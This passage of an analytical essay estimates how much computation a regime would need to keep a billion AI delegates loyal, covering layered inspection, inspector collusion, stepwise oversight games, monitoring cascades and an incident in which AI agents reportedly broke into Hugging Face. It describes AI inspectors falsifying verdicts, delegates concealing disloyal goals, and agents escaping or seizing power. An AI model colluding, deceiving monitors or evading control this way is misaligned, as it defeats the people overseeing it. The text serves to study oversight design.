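Since a disloyal inspector could approve its allies, the regime has to inspect its inspectors as well, which it can do in layers. Each inspector in the lowest layer covers k delegates, each inspector in the next layer covers k of those inspectors, and so on up to the centre, which is the regime itself. The number k is the span. (In an earlier formula, k was the number of state checks per year.)

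With M delegates, the lowest layer has M/k inspectors, the next has M/k², and the total is

*M/k + M/k² + M/k³ + … ≈ M ÷ (k − 1).*

If every inspector uses as much computation as a delegate, the verification share for a span of k is 1 ÷ (k − 1). A billion delegates require about 111 million inspectors (11%) with a span of 10, or about 10 million (1%) with a span of 100. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, gives nearly the same formula for the number of managers in a company and puts a human manager's usual span at 4 to 10.

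Most of this computation goes to inspecting delegates. At a span of 100, all the layers above the lowest add only 0.01% of the delegates' computation.

An inspector's span, the number of delegates it can cover, depends on how thorough and how frequent its audits are. An inspector that runs as fast as a delegate processes about 1.6 billion tokens a year, enough for 1,600 audits of a million tokens each. It can cover 1,600 delegates with yearly audits, but only about four with daily audits. In the daily case, the upper layers raise the number of inspectors from 23% to 30% of the number of delegates.

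### More expensive inspectors near the centre

The regime may want its higher inspectors to be larger models or to work more thoroughly. If an inspector uses c times as much computation as each of those it covers, then

*verification share = c/k + (c/k)² + (c/k)³ + … = c ÷ (k − c).*

With c = 3 and k = 10, inspection uses 43% as much computation as the workforce, and with a span of 100 it uses 3.1%. This total stays bounded as layers are added only if c is smaller than k. If they are equal, each layer uses as much computation as the entire workforce, so nine layers would use nine times as much. Even at c = 3, an inspector nine layers up would use nearly 20,000 times as much computation as a delegate.

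A regime whose centre is less capable than its delegates, as a human ruler might be, could instead use small trusted models near the top to check larger ones below. With c = 0.5 and a span of 10, the share would be only 5.3%, but each inspector would have to judge a model more capable than itself.

### Wide spans and deep chains

The centre relies on every link between itself and a delegate. If each link is sound with probability 0.99, and links fail independently, a chain of L links is sound with probability 0.99^L. In the table, each inspector is the size of a delegate and works full time, and the centre counts as the top layer.

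| Span | Layers | Verification share | Tokens per subject per year | Chain sound | Error per link that lowers this to 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11% | 160 million | 91% | 1% |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 16 million | 95% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 1.6 million | 97% | 3% |

Wider spans need less computation and have fewer links that can fail, but they leave less computation for inspecting each subject. The last column gives the increase in error per link that would cancel the gain in reliability. Widening the span from 10 to 100 makes the chain more reliable if inspecting with a tenth of the tokens multiplies the error per link by less than 1.8.

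Suppose the error per link grows as k^β. The number of layers is proportional to 1 ÷ ln k, so the chance of a broken chain is roughly proportional to k^β ÷ ln k, which is smallest when

*k = e^(1/β).*

The most reliable span is about 7 for β = 1/2 and about 55 for β = 1/4. Nobody has measured β for AI inspectors. The formula also leaves out price, which favours wider spans.

A bad link also does more damage the closer it is to the centre. At the bottom it hides one delegate, but with a span of 10, one disloyal inspector just below the centre leaves 100 million delegates without trustworthy inspection. At a 1% error rate, the chance that at least one of the ten inspectors at that level is unsound is 9.6%.

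Strengthening the upper links takes little extra inspection. Forethought suggests taking a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to remove random drift. If three independent inspectors voted on every inspector at a span of 100, the share would rise only from 1.01% to 1.03%. The error on those links would fall from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance of a sound chain would rise from 95% to 99%.

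The regime could also use narrower spans near the top. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, which balances managers' wages against delays in decisions, concludes that spans should widen towards the bottom. With a span of 100 in the lowest layer and 10 above it, the share would be 1.1%. The hierarchy would then have eight layers instead of five, so closer inspection near the top would have to reduce errors enough to make up for the three extra layers.

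### Loss of control in firms

Economists have used similar formulas to ask why companies don't grow without limit. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, proposed that each subordinate carries out only a fraction α of a superior's intentions. With n levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

*α^(n − 1).*

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the model in detail. Williamson based it partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or drawing along a chain. In one chain, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had redrawn it. Williamson also assumed that wages rise by a fixed factor at each level, which makes the managers' wage bill follow the c ÷ (k − c) formula above. With both assumptions,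 a company eventually loses more from another level than it gains.

Later economists disputed that conclusion. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that extra layers don't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, but may limit it if they can. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Camacho and White (1981) refuted this mathematically in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*.

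Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined several earlier models and let the firm choose its span, its number of levels, and everyone's wages and effort. In the best arrangement, effort and wages fall towards the bottom, and workers exert less effort as the hierarchy grows. Goubko and Mishin report that profit keeps rising with size in that model, so loss of control doesn't stop growth. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, reached the opposite result with a model in which agents exploit private information and the hierarchy's length affects how much this costs.

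Real companies are a limited guide. Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, notes that no US business at the time had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. The example regime has a thousand times as many delegates, but it would need only nine layers above them, even with a span of 10.

### What changes when the inspectors are copies

Several causes of control loss in companies are weaker for software. A computer can pass a verdict through nine layers without changing a word, and the centre can read the original record instead of a subordinate's account. Bartlett's effect occurs only where an inspector has to summarise, for example by reducing a million tokens to a paragraph. Software earns no wages, and its effort depends largely on its training.

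The condition Calvo and Wellisz considered favourable is also easier to meet, because the regime can inspect a copy of a delegate's running state without the delegate knowing. A delegate may still suspect from a test's contents that it is staged, as the experiments on Claude showed.

Working hours limit how many people a human manager can oversee, but the regime can run a million copies of one inspector, study their shared version once and reset each copy after every verdict. The centre would then rely mainly on two judgements, that the inspector version is sound and that its copies assess delegates correctly. The hash checks described earlier would confirm that each copy runs the right weights. This arrangement would leave little need for intermediate layers.

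Relying on one inspector version also changes how errors add up. If nine links fail independently 1% of the time, about 9% of chains are broken at any moment, but the rest still work. If all the links depend on one version that has a 1% chance of being disloyal, there is a 1% chance that every link has this fault, and otherwise none does. Fewer chains are broken on average, but the worst case is a complete failure of inspection. A majority vote among copies doesn't help, because the copies would agree. A vote among three unrelated versions would, and studying the two extra versions would add about 0.6% at the earlier estimate of 1e27 FLOP each.

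van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. By this they mean that control has fallen so low that the superior no longer has the information to diagnose the problem. Resets weaken the argument for software, since a regime can restore an inspector to its tested state every day without diagnosing anything. They don't help if the tested state was faulty.

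### Inspectors who side with the inspected

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) treats supervisors as agents who may form coalitions with the people they supervise, and argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervisory effort and communication. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what an inspection found from one who accepts payment to stop inspecting.

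A skipped inspection is fairly easy to catch from logs, since an inspector that did no work leaves no record of computation. A false report is harder to detect, because the inspector may have done all the work and then written the wrong verdict. Two AI copies with the same concealed goal can collude without a payment, because the same outcome already serves both. This is a good reason not to use a delegate's own version to inspect it.

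Human agencies rotate inspectors to keep them from becoming too close to those they oversee, and Idowu and colleagues list rotation among the precautions against collusion. The regime could rotate inspectors after every audit at almost no cost. If 1% of inspectors were disloyal and assignments were fixed, 1% of disloyal delegates would have a permanent protector. If assignments were random, a disloyal delegate would have a one-in-a-million chance of drawing disloyal inspectors in three consecutive audits.

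Idowu and colleagues also suggest leniency, which in competition law gives immunity to the first cartel member to confess. For AI agents, earlier disclosures would bring larger benefits. That could divide competing agents, but copies that share a goal may not care which of them escapes punishment.

### Overseeing a more capable system in steps

The calculations so far set the reliability of a link at 99% without evidence. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate it with the chess-style model of oversight described earlier. They rated each language model twice on the Elo scale used in chess, once as the overseer and once as the system trying to defeat oversight. The chance that the overseer wins is

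*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)),*

where the gap is the other system's rating in the game minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a gap of 400 points gives it 9%.

The researchers tested models in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens. They then fitted lines relating models' performance in each role to their general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers.

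To oversee a much stronger system, a regime could proceed in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. All the steps have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If general ability helps both sides equally, and the steps are equal, then

*chance of success = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((G/n − A) ÷ 400))]^n,*

where G is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of steps, and A is the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general ability. Engels and colleagues calculated the result for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and chose the best. The table applies the formula to a gap of 400.

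| Overseer's advantage (A) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

Each added step makes the others easier but adds another chance to fail. If the game doesn't favour the overseer, a single step is best. If it strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches G × ln 10 ÷ 400, where G is the gap. That is about two steps for a gap of 400 and nine for a gap of 1,500.

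At a gap of 400, the lines fitted to the four games give a best chance of success of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even Debate's 51.7% is poor, because a judge picking sides at random would be right half the time. All four chances generally fell as the gap widened.

These are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The researchers played only single steps and multiplied the results, although failures in real oversight may not be independent. They also instructed the models to deceive, and such deception may differ from the kind a model learns on its own.

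In a large regime, most links would join systems of similar ability. The model gives those links a 99% success rate only if the overseer has an advantage of about 800 points. Resets, full logs and access to activations might provide that advantage, but the four games didn't test them. The number of ability steps depends on the gap between the centre and its strongest delegates, not on how many delegates there are. Each extra step adds one more version to study, which takes about 0.3% of a year's computation, so reliability limits the number of steps more than computation does.

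The regime would have to repeat the process whenever it introduced stronger delegates. If each round fails with probability p and a single failure is permanent, the number of rounds after which control is as likely lost as kept is

*ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − p).*

At a 1% failure rate this is 69 rounds, which is almost six years if rounds are monthly.

### Re-inspecting a sample of verdicts

A second inspector can check some of the first one's verdicts. Re-inspecting a random fraction f at every layer multiplies the amount of inspection by 1 + f, so with a span of 100 and f = 10%, the share rises from 1.01% to 1.11%. The regime would have to save the text of each subject's context and memory so that both inspectors read the same evidence. At roughly four bytes per token, a million tokens for each of a billion delegates would take about 4 petabytes. Saving the activations as well would take far more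 space, but an inspector could recompute them when needed by running the text through the same version of the delegate.

Re-inspecting 10% of verdicts does little to correct individual mistakes. Even if the second inspector is always right, the error per link falls only from 1% to 0.9%, and a five-layer chain is sound 95.6% of the time instead of 95.1%. Re-inspecting every verdict would double the share to about 2%, but if the two inspectors' errors were independent, the error per link would fall to 0.01% and the chain would be sound 99.95% of the time.

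A small sample is better at catching inspectors who falsify often than those who falsify rarely. Suppose an inspector gives 1,600 verdicts a year and falsifies 10% of them. Re-inspecting 1% of its work, or 16 verdicts, has an 81% chance of exposing at least one false verdict. If the inspector falsifies only a single verdict to protect an ally, the chance is 1%.

Catching a bad inspector means reinspecting everything below it. With a span of 10 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 8% of delegates would have at least one wrongly flagged inspector above them in each round. Repeating all the inspections below those inspectors would raise the share from 11% to about 12%.

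The centre can also sample verdicts directly from the lowest layer, without relying on the layers between. If it re-inspects 300 verdicts at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that layer's verdicts are wrong. At a million tokens per re-inspection, this takes about a fifth of the computation one delegate uses in a year.

But nearly all of those verdicts would concern loyal delegates, so the sample would give little information about how often inspectors miss disloyal ones. To measure that, the regime would have to slip a few hundred deliberately disloyal delegates into routine inspections, though, as noted earlier, planted disloyalty may be easier to find than real disloyalty.

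### Dividing one mind among many inspectors

Forethought also suggests that many AI systems could each analyse a small part of one mind. This would help if the mind were too large for one inspector, or if studying all of it might corrupt an inspector. Forethought doesn't estimate the resources this would take, but the example regime's figures allow an estimate.

If a million inspectors each study 100,000 of a version's 100 billion parameters, with a million tokens apiece, they use 2e23 FLOP in total, about as much as 600 delegates use in a year. That is a tiny amount if many delegates share the version, but inspecting each of a billion delegates separately would take about 600 times as much computation as all of them use in a year.

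Inspectors also have to examine the parts together, since a disloyal goal might depend on parts that look harmless on their own. Comparing every pair would require 500 billion comparisons. At a million tokens each, these would use almost a third of the workforce's yearly computation.

Combining the reports in layers would take far less compute. If each inspector merged 10 reports, about 111,000 more inspectors could combine them all in six layers, adding only 11% to the original 2e23 FLOP. But every merge is a summary, so Williamson's loss of control applies again. If each layer keeps 99% of the relevant information, 94% reaches the top, but if each keeps 90%, only 53% does.

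False alarms multiply as well. If inspectors wrongly flag 1% of the parts, they will flag 10,000 parts of a loyal version. But a disloyal inspector can hide only what is in its own part. Assigning three inspectors to every part would still use less computation than 2,000 delegates do in a year.

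## Adding up the bill as a share of total computation

The total computation needed for inspection depends heavily on how many versions the regime introduces and how large a model it needs to read its delegates' work. The table adds up the estimates so far for three cases. Every figure is a share of the 3.2e29 FLOP that the example regime's billion delegates use for their work in a year.

| Item | Favourable case | Middle case | Unfavourable case |
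|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkits for reading new versions | 0.95% (20 versions) | 0.95% (20 versions) | 47.5% (1,000 versions) |
| Monitoring of all activity | 1% (cascade) | 1% (cascade) | 100% (reader as large as the delegate) |
| Checks on which weights ran | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Daily audits of critical posts, plus a deep random sample | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Yearly audit of every delegate | 0.06% | Included in the hierarchy | Included in the hierarchy |
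| Inspection hierarchy with a span of 100 | None | 1% | 1% |
| One activation in 10,000 put into words | None | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 2.3% | 6.2% | 152% |

The favourable total is about 7e27 FLOP. That would occupy 23,000 to 230,000 of the eight-chip machines described at the start, in addition to the one to ten million that run the delegates.

In the middle case, a more cautious regime adds a natural language autoencoder and replaces the yearly audits with full-time inspectors, who have enough computation to audit each delegate about 16 times a year. The 3% for descriptions is the low estimate. Longer descriptions and a full-sized model to read them would raise it to 10%, and the total to about 13%.

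In the unfavourable case, probes and small readers miss too much, so every delegate needs a reader of its own size, and a toolkit built for one version doesn't work on the next. Inspection then takes one and a half times as much computation as the delegates' work. This total doesn't include inspecting the readers. If each reader also needed a reader, every further layer would add another 100% of the computation used for the delegates' work, with no limit.

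A larger total doesn't guarantee a higher detection rate, because even in the unfavourable case, inspections could miss a delegate that is waiting for a rare signal.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table starts from the favourable case and multiplies one input at a time.

| Input | Favourable value | Total at ten times that value | Total at a hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions per year | 20 | 10.8% | 96% |
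| Audits of every delegate per year | 1 | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Size of a model that reads everything | 1% of the delegate's | 11.3% | 101% |

Audit frequency matters least, because a million tokens is small compared with a year's work. Auditing everyone ten times as often would add only 0.6 percentage points. The last column also gives the total for a single yearly audit of 100 million tokens. Auditing becomes a large item only when it is daily, at 23%.

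The number of versions matters much more, though how much depends on whether a clean result for one version still holds after an update. Guan and colleagues trained three models to prefer safe answers to harmful ones, which cut the average success rate of one jailbreak attack to 2.7%. After further training on harmless instructions, the same attack succeeded 43.6% of the time. The regime would therefore have to check every updated version again, but it might not need a new toolkit each time. If adapting an existing toolkit took a tenth of the computation, a thousand versions would take 4.8% of total computation instead of 47.5%.

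The size of the reading model is harder to predict. The cascade's share is about 1% because a model roughly a sixth of the delegate's size reads about 5.5% of the work. If that model had to be as large as the delegate, the share would rise to 5.5%. If the probes also had to send it half of the work, the share would rise to 50%.

Better methods have already greatly reduced the computation needed for inspection. With Anthropic's earlier classifiers instead of the cascade, the favourable total would be 25%.

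Reusing the delegate's own activations may save more computation. In tests described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Detectors made by retraining the model's final layer did better than separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. A separate reader that large would take 25% of the delegates' computation. If a retrained layer takes as much computation as one of the delegate's 80 layers, it would add about 1.3%. But these tests measured how well the detectors spot jailbreaks, and detecting disloyalty may require a larger reader.

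Delegate size is fixed in both tables. If the computation for building a toolkit grows with roughly the square of the delegate's size, as in the earlier rough estimate, a tenfold increase in size would raise the toolkit line in the favourable case from 0.95% to 9.5%.

### Why the number of delegates drops out

With V for the number of new versions and M for the number of delegates, the share is

*V × cost per version ÷ (M × work per delegate) + inspection per delegate ÷ work per delegate.*

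The second term doesn't depend on M, the number of delegates, because doubling the delegates doubles both the computation spent on monitoring and auditing them and the total it is measured against. The first term shrinks as M grows, because more delegates share each toolkit. With ten billion delegates and 20 new versions a year, toolkits would take about 0.1% of total computation.

The same term makes inspection take far more computation relative to the work in a small regime. With 100 million delegates, 20 toolkits would take 9.5% as much computation as all the work, and with a million delegates they would take 9.5 times as much as the work. A small regime would have to use far fewer versions or obtain toolkits from someone else.

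The number of versions may also rise with the number of delegates. If the regime adds a new version for every 50 million delegates, the toolkit line stays at 0.95% of total computation however many delegates there are. If every delegate learns privately and needs its own toolkit, the line rises to about 47 million percent, so the regime would have to forbid private learning or manage without toolkits.

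### One-to-one surveillance in *AGI and Lock-in*

*AGI and Lock-in* is much more reassuring about the resources constant surveillance would require. Forethought imagines a dominant institution that assigns one loyal AI to watch each person who doesn't share its goals, and argues that this would take only "a small fraction of total productive capacity".

In 2022, renting a machine with eight A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Forethought thinks such a machine probably matches or exceeds the computation of a human brain. Running one around the clock to watch one person would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computation has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, so ten years later this might cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year. Forethought expects AGI to speed up this fall and make society much richer, and concludes that AI systems will probably far outnumber people.

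That last step carries the argument. If each watcher uses as much computation as an average AI worker, then

*surveillance share = number watched ÷ number of AI workers.*

Watching eight billion people would take 0.8% of the computation of a trillion AI workers. The example regime has only a billion AI workers, so it would need eight times its whole workforce to watch everyone.

When the AI workers themselves are being watched, the two numbers are equal and the share is 100%, whether there are a billion workers or a trillion. Cheaper chips don't lower the share, because they make the work cheaper too. Forethought's argument is consistent with this, because it assumes that the AI workers are already loyal and relies on tests, resets and supervision to keep them so. But its conclusion about watching people doesn't apply to the cost of checking that the AI workers are loyal.

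A narrower version does apply here. Forethought suggests that the institution might need to control only access to weapons, escape into space and perhaps the spread of some ideas. The regime could likewise give a full-sized reader only to the million delegates in critical posts, which would take 0.1% of the workforce's computation. Adding a reader for each of those readers would take another 0.1%, and nine such layers would take only 0.9%.

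### What rivals change

A regime without rivals might tolerate even the unfavourable case. Forethought notes that a dominant institution could stop anyone from using competing AI, so it could keep its own systems loyal by "highly inefficient methods", such as devoting a lot of time and resources to understanding how they think. At a verification share of 152%, about 40% of the regime's computation would still go to useful work. A very rich regime may not mind losing the rest, especially if extra wealth would do little to advance its goals.

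Such a regime could also reduce the computation needed for inspection. Forethought thinks AI of roughly human ability would be enough to keep an institution stable, so the regime could stop developing stronger delegates. If it also stopped introducing new versions, the toolkit line would disappear after the first year and the favourable total would fall to 1.3%. The regime could also start with modest inspection and add more over decades, since stability doesn't have to be perfect from the beginning.

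Rivals make all of this harder. Suppose a rival inspects nothing, and both sides put their output into more computation, so that each grows in proportion to the computation it uses for work. If they start out equal, then after the rival has doubled in size n times,

*regime's size ÷ rival's size = 2^(−n × v ÷ (1 + v)),*

where v is the regime's verification share. After ten doublings, the regime would be 14% smaller than the rival in the favourable case and 33% smaller in the middle case. In the unfavourable case it would have only about 1.5% of the rival's computation.

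The rival's delegates might betray it. If uninspected delegates had a 5% chance of seizing power each year and the ten doublings took ten years, the rival would have a 40% chance of losing control. A regime that was 14% smaller but still in control might prefer its own position. These numbers are invented, and the regime's own inspections might also fail.

Competition could also raise the verification share. To keep pace, the regime would have to introduce new versions more often and accept more capable delegates that are harder to read, which would raise the two inputs that affect the share most.

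### What human societies spend on supervision

Human societies also use a large part of their labour to make people follow rules. Jayadev and Bowles (2006), in *Guard labor*, call this work guard labour and include police, private guards, soldiers and workplace supervisors. They also count unemployed people beyond the number who are between jobs, because fear of losing their jobs disciplines workers.

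According to an article by the two economists quoted on Econlib (2007), guard labour made up about a quarter of the US labour force, four times the fraction in 1890 and more than twice the fraction in Sweden. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, found that guard labour rose from 19.5% of the US labour force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017.

The verification share divides inspection by work alone, while these figures are shares of the whole labour force, so we have to convert them before comparing. A quarter of the labour force is 33% of the other three quarters, and 29.4% is 42% of the remaining 70.6%. The favourable and middle totals are far below that, and the unfavourable total is almost four times as high.

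The comparison is loose because the measure is disputed. Econlib objects that supervisors, the largest group in the measure, may add value by making production more efficient. If they only took other people's output, firms could profit by supervising less, and workers would do better to leave and employ themselves.

An earlier working paper, Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, contains a partial answer. In its model, workers choose how hard to work, and each employer chooses a wage w and an amount of monitoring m to get the most effort e for its money. At the best choice,

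*extra effort from another unit of w = extra effort from another unit of m = e ÷ (w + m).*

No firm could profit by monitoring less than this on its own, because it would lose effort worth more than it saved. But this also means that monitoring raises output, which supports Econlib's view that supervisors aren't purely a burden. The measure also includes soldiers who defend a country from outsiders, and the regime's inspection budget has no equivalent.

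The working paper's more useful point for the regime is that some kinds of obedience take far fewer resources to secure than others. People drive on the agreed side of the road with little enforcement, and in some countries they pay their taxes largely voluntarily. Rules that depend on coercion can take far more resources, as in some authoritarian and colonial states. For AI delegates, loyalty training serves the purpose of a shared norm. The more the regime can trust that training, the less enforcement it needs.

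Technology can also reduce the resources that monitoring takes. Bowles and Jayadev describe how US trucking companies in the 1980s installed trip recorders that showed how fast drivers had driven and how long they had stopped. The companies' drivers slowed down, and the companies took business from drivers who owned their trucks. The regime's logs could likewise make it easier to monitor conduct that leaves a record, but, like trip recorders, they can't show what someone intends to do next year.

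### OpenAI's goal of monitoring every model that uses tools

OpenAI already aims for something like the monitoring line in the budget. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, it set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought in all workloads where a model is connected to tools. Before the incident, it had mainly monitored its own staff's use of coding agents. It has since extended monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The monitors check reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of behaviour such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards.

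Nearly every delegate in the example regime would use tools, so the same goal would cover almost all of them. The computation required would depend on the size of the monitor.

OpenAI also has a check that takes less computation, in which a second model reviews an agent's action before it happens, but only if the action needs special permissions. In preliminary experiments, this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident. If the actions that need special permissions and the context needed to judge them made up 1% of the delegates' tokens, a reviewer as large as a delegate would use only about 1% as much computation as the delegates.

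OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had already studied that incident closely. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misbehaviour in a single run is different from raising useful alarms across millions of runs.

If each of the billion delegates completed one run a day and one run in 10,000 triggered an alert, people would have 100,000 alerts to review every day. The regime could leave most of this reviewing to AI, but then it would have to inspect the AI reviewers too.

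### Costs that aren't computation

The verification share leaves out some drawbacks of inspection, including delay. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, an example delegate could process 180,000 tokens, and a fast plot might succeed.

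The monitor also takes time to detect a problem. When Guan and colleagues tested monitors on answers still being written, Qwen3Guard typically raised its first alarm 3% of the way through the harmful answers it caught. One probe took until 14% and another until 29%. Checking before an action avoids the risk of catching a problem too late, but it delays the work. A million-token audit before every irreversible decision would delay each one by more than five hours if the auditor worked at the delegates' speed.

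False alarms also stop loyal delegates from working. Suppose a probe gives a verdict every 1,000 tokens, 0.05% of its verdicts on loyal delegates are false alarms, and each alarm pauses the delegate for half an hour. A loyal delegate would stop about once every 11 hours and lose 4% of its working time, more than the whole favourable budget. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would lose almost half. Automatic reviewers could shorten the pauses, and the regime could let delegates keep working during a review if they couldn't do serious harm.

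Resets also interrupt work. A delegate needs 4.6% of its time to read a briefing after each daily reset, and it may need much longer to recover a half-formed idea. Nobody has measured how much work a regime would lose this way.

Storage limits what inspectors can look at later. A year of the delegates' text would fill about 6 exabytes (6 million terabytes), and a year of activations from a single layer would fill about 32,000 exabytes. Saving one layer's activation for only one token in 10,000 would reduce that to about 3 exabytes, but inspectors would have to re-run the delegate to see any other activations.

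Inspection might also harm the delegates, if they can be harmed. Forethought has the same ethical worry about some loyalty tests as about resets. But it adds that harm to such different minds might not resemble harm to people, and that developers may be able to design systems that these practices don't harm.

The methods that use the least computation aren't always the least likely to cause harm. A probe only reads numbers that the delegate computes anyway. A staged test may create a copy of the delegate, put it through an invented crisis and delete it afterwards. Yearly audits of this kind would use only 0.06% of the workforce's computation, but they would create a billion temporary copies a year and run them for up to 630,000 years in total. Daily resets would end 365 billion separate histories a year. If either practice harmed the delegates, a regime designed to protect them might use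 more readers and probes instead, even if verification then took a much larger share of computation.
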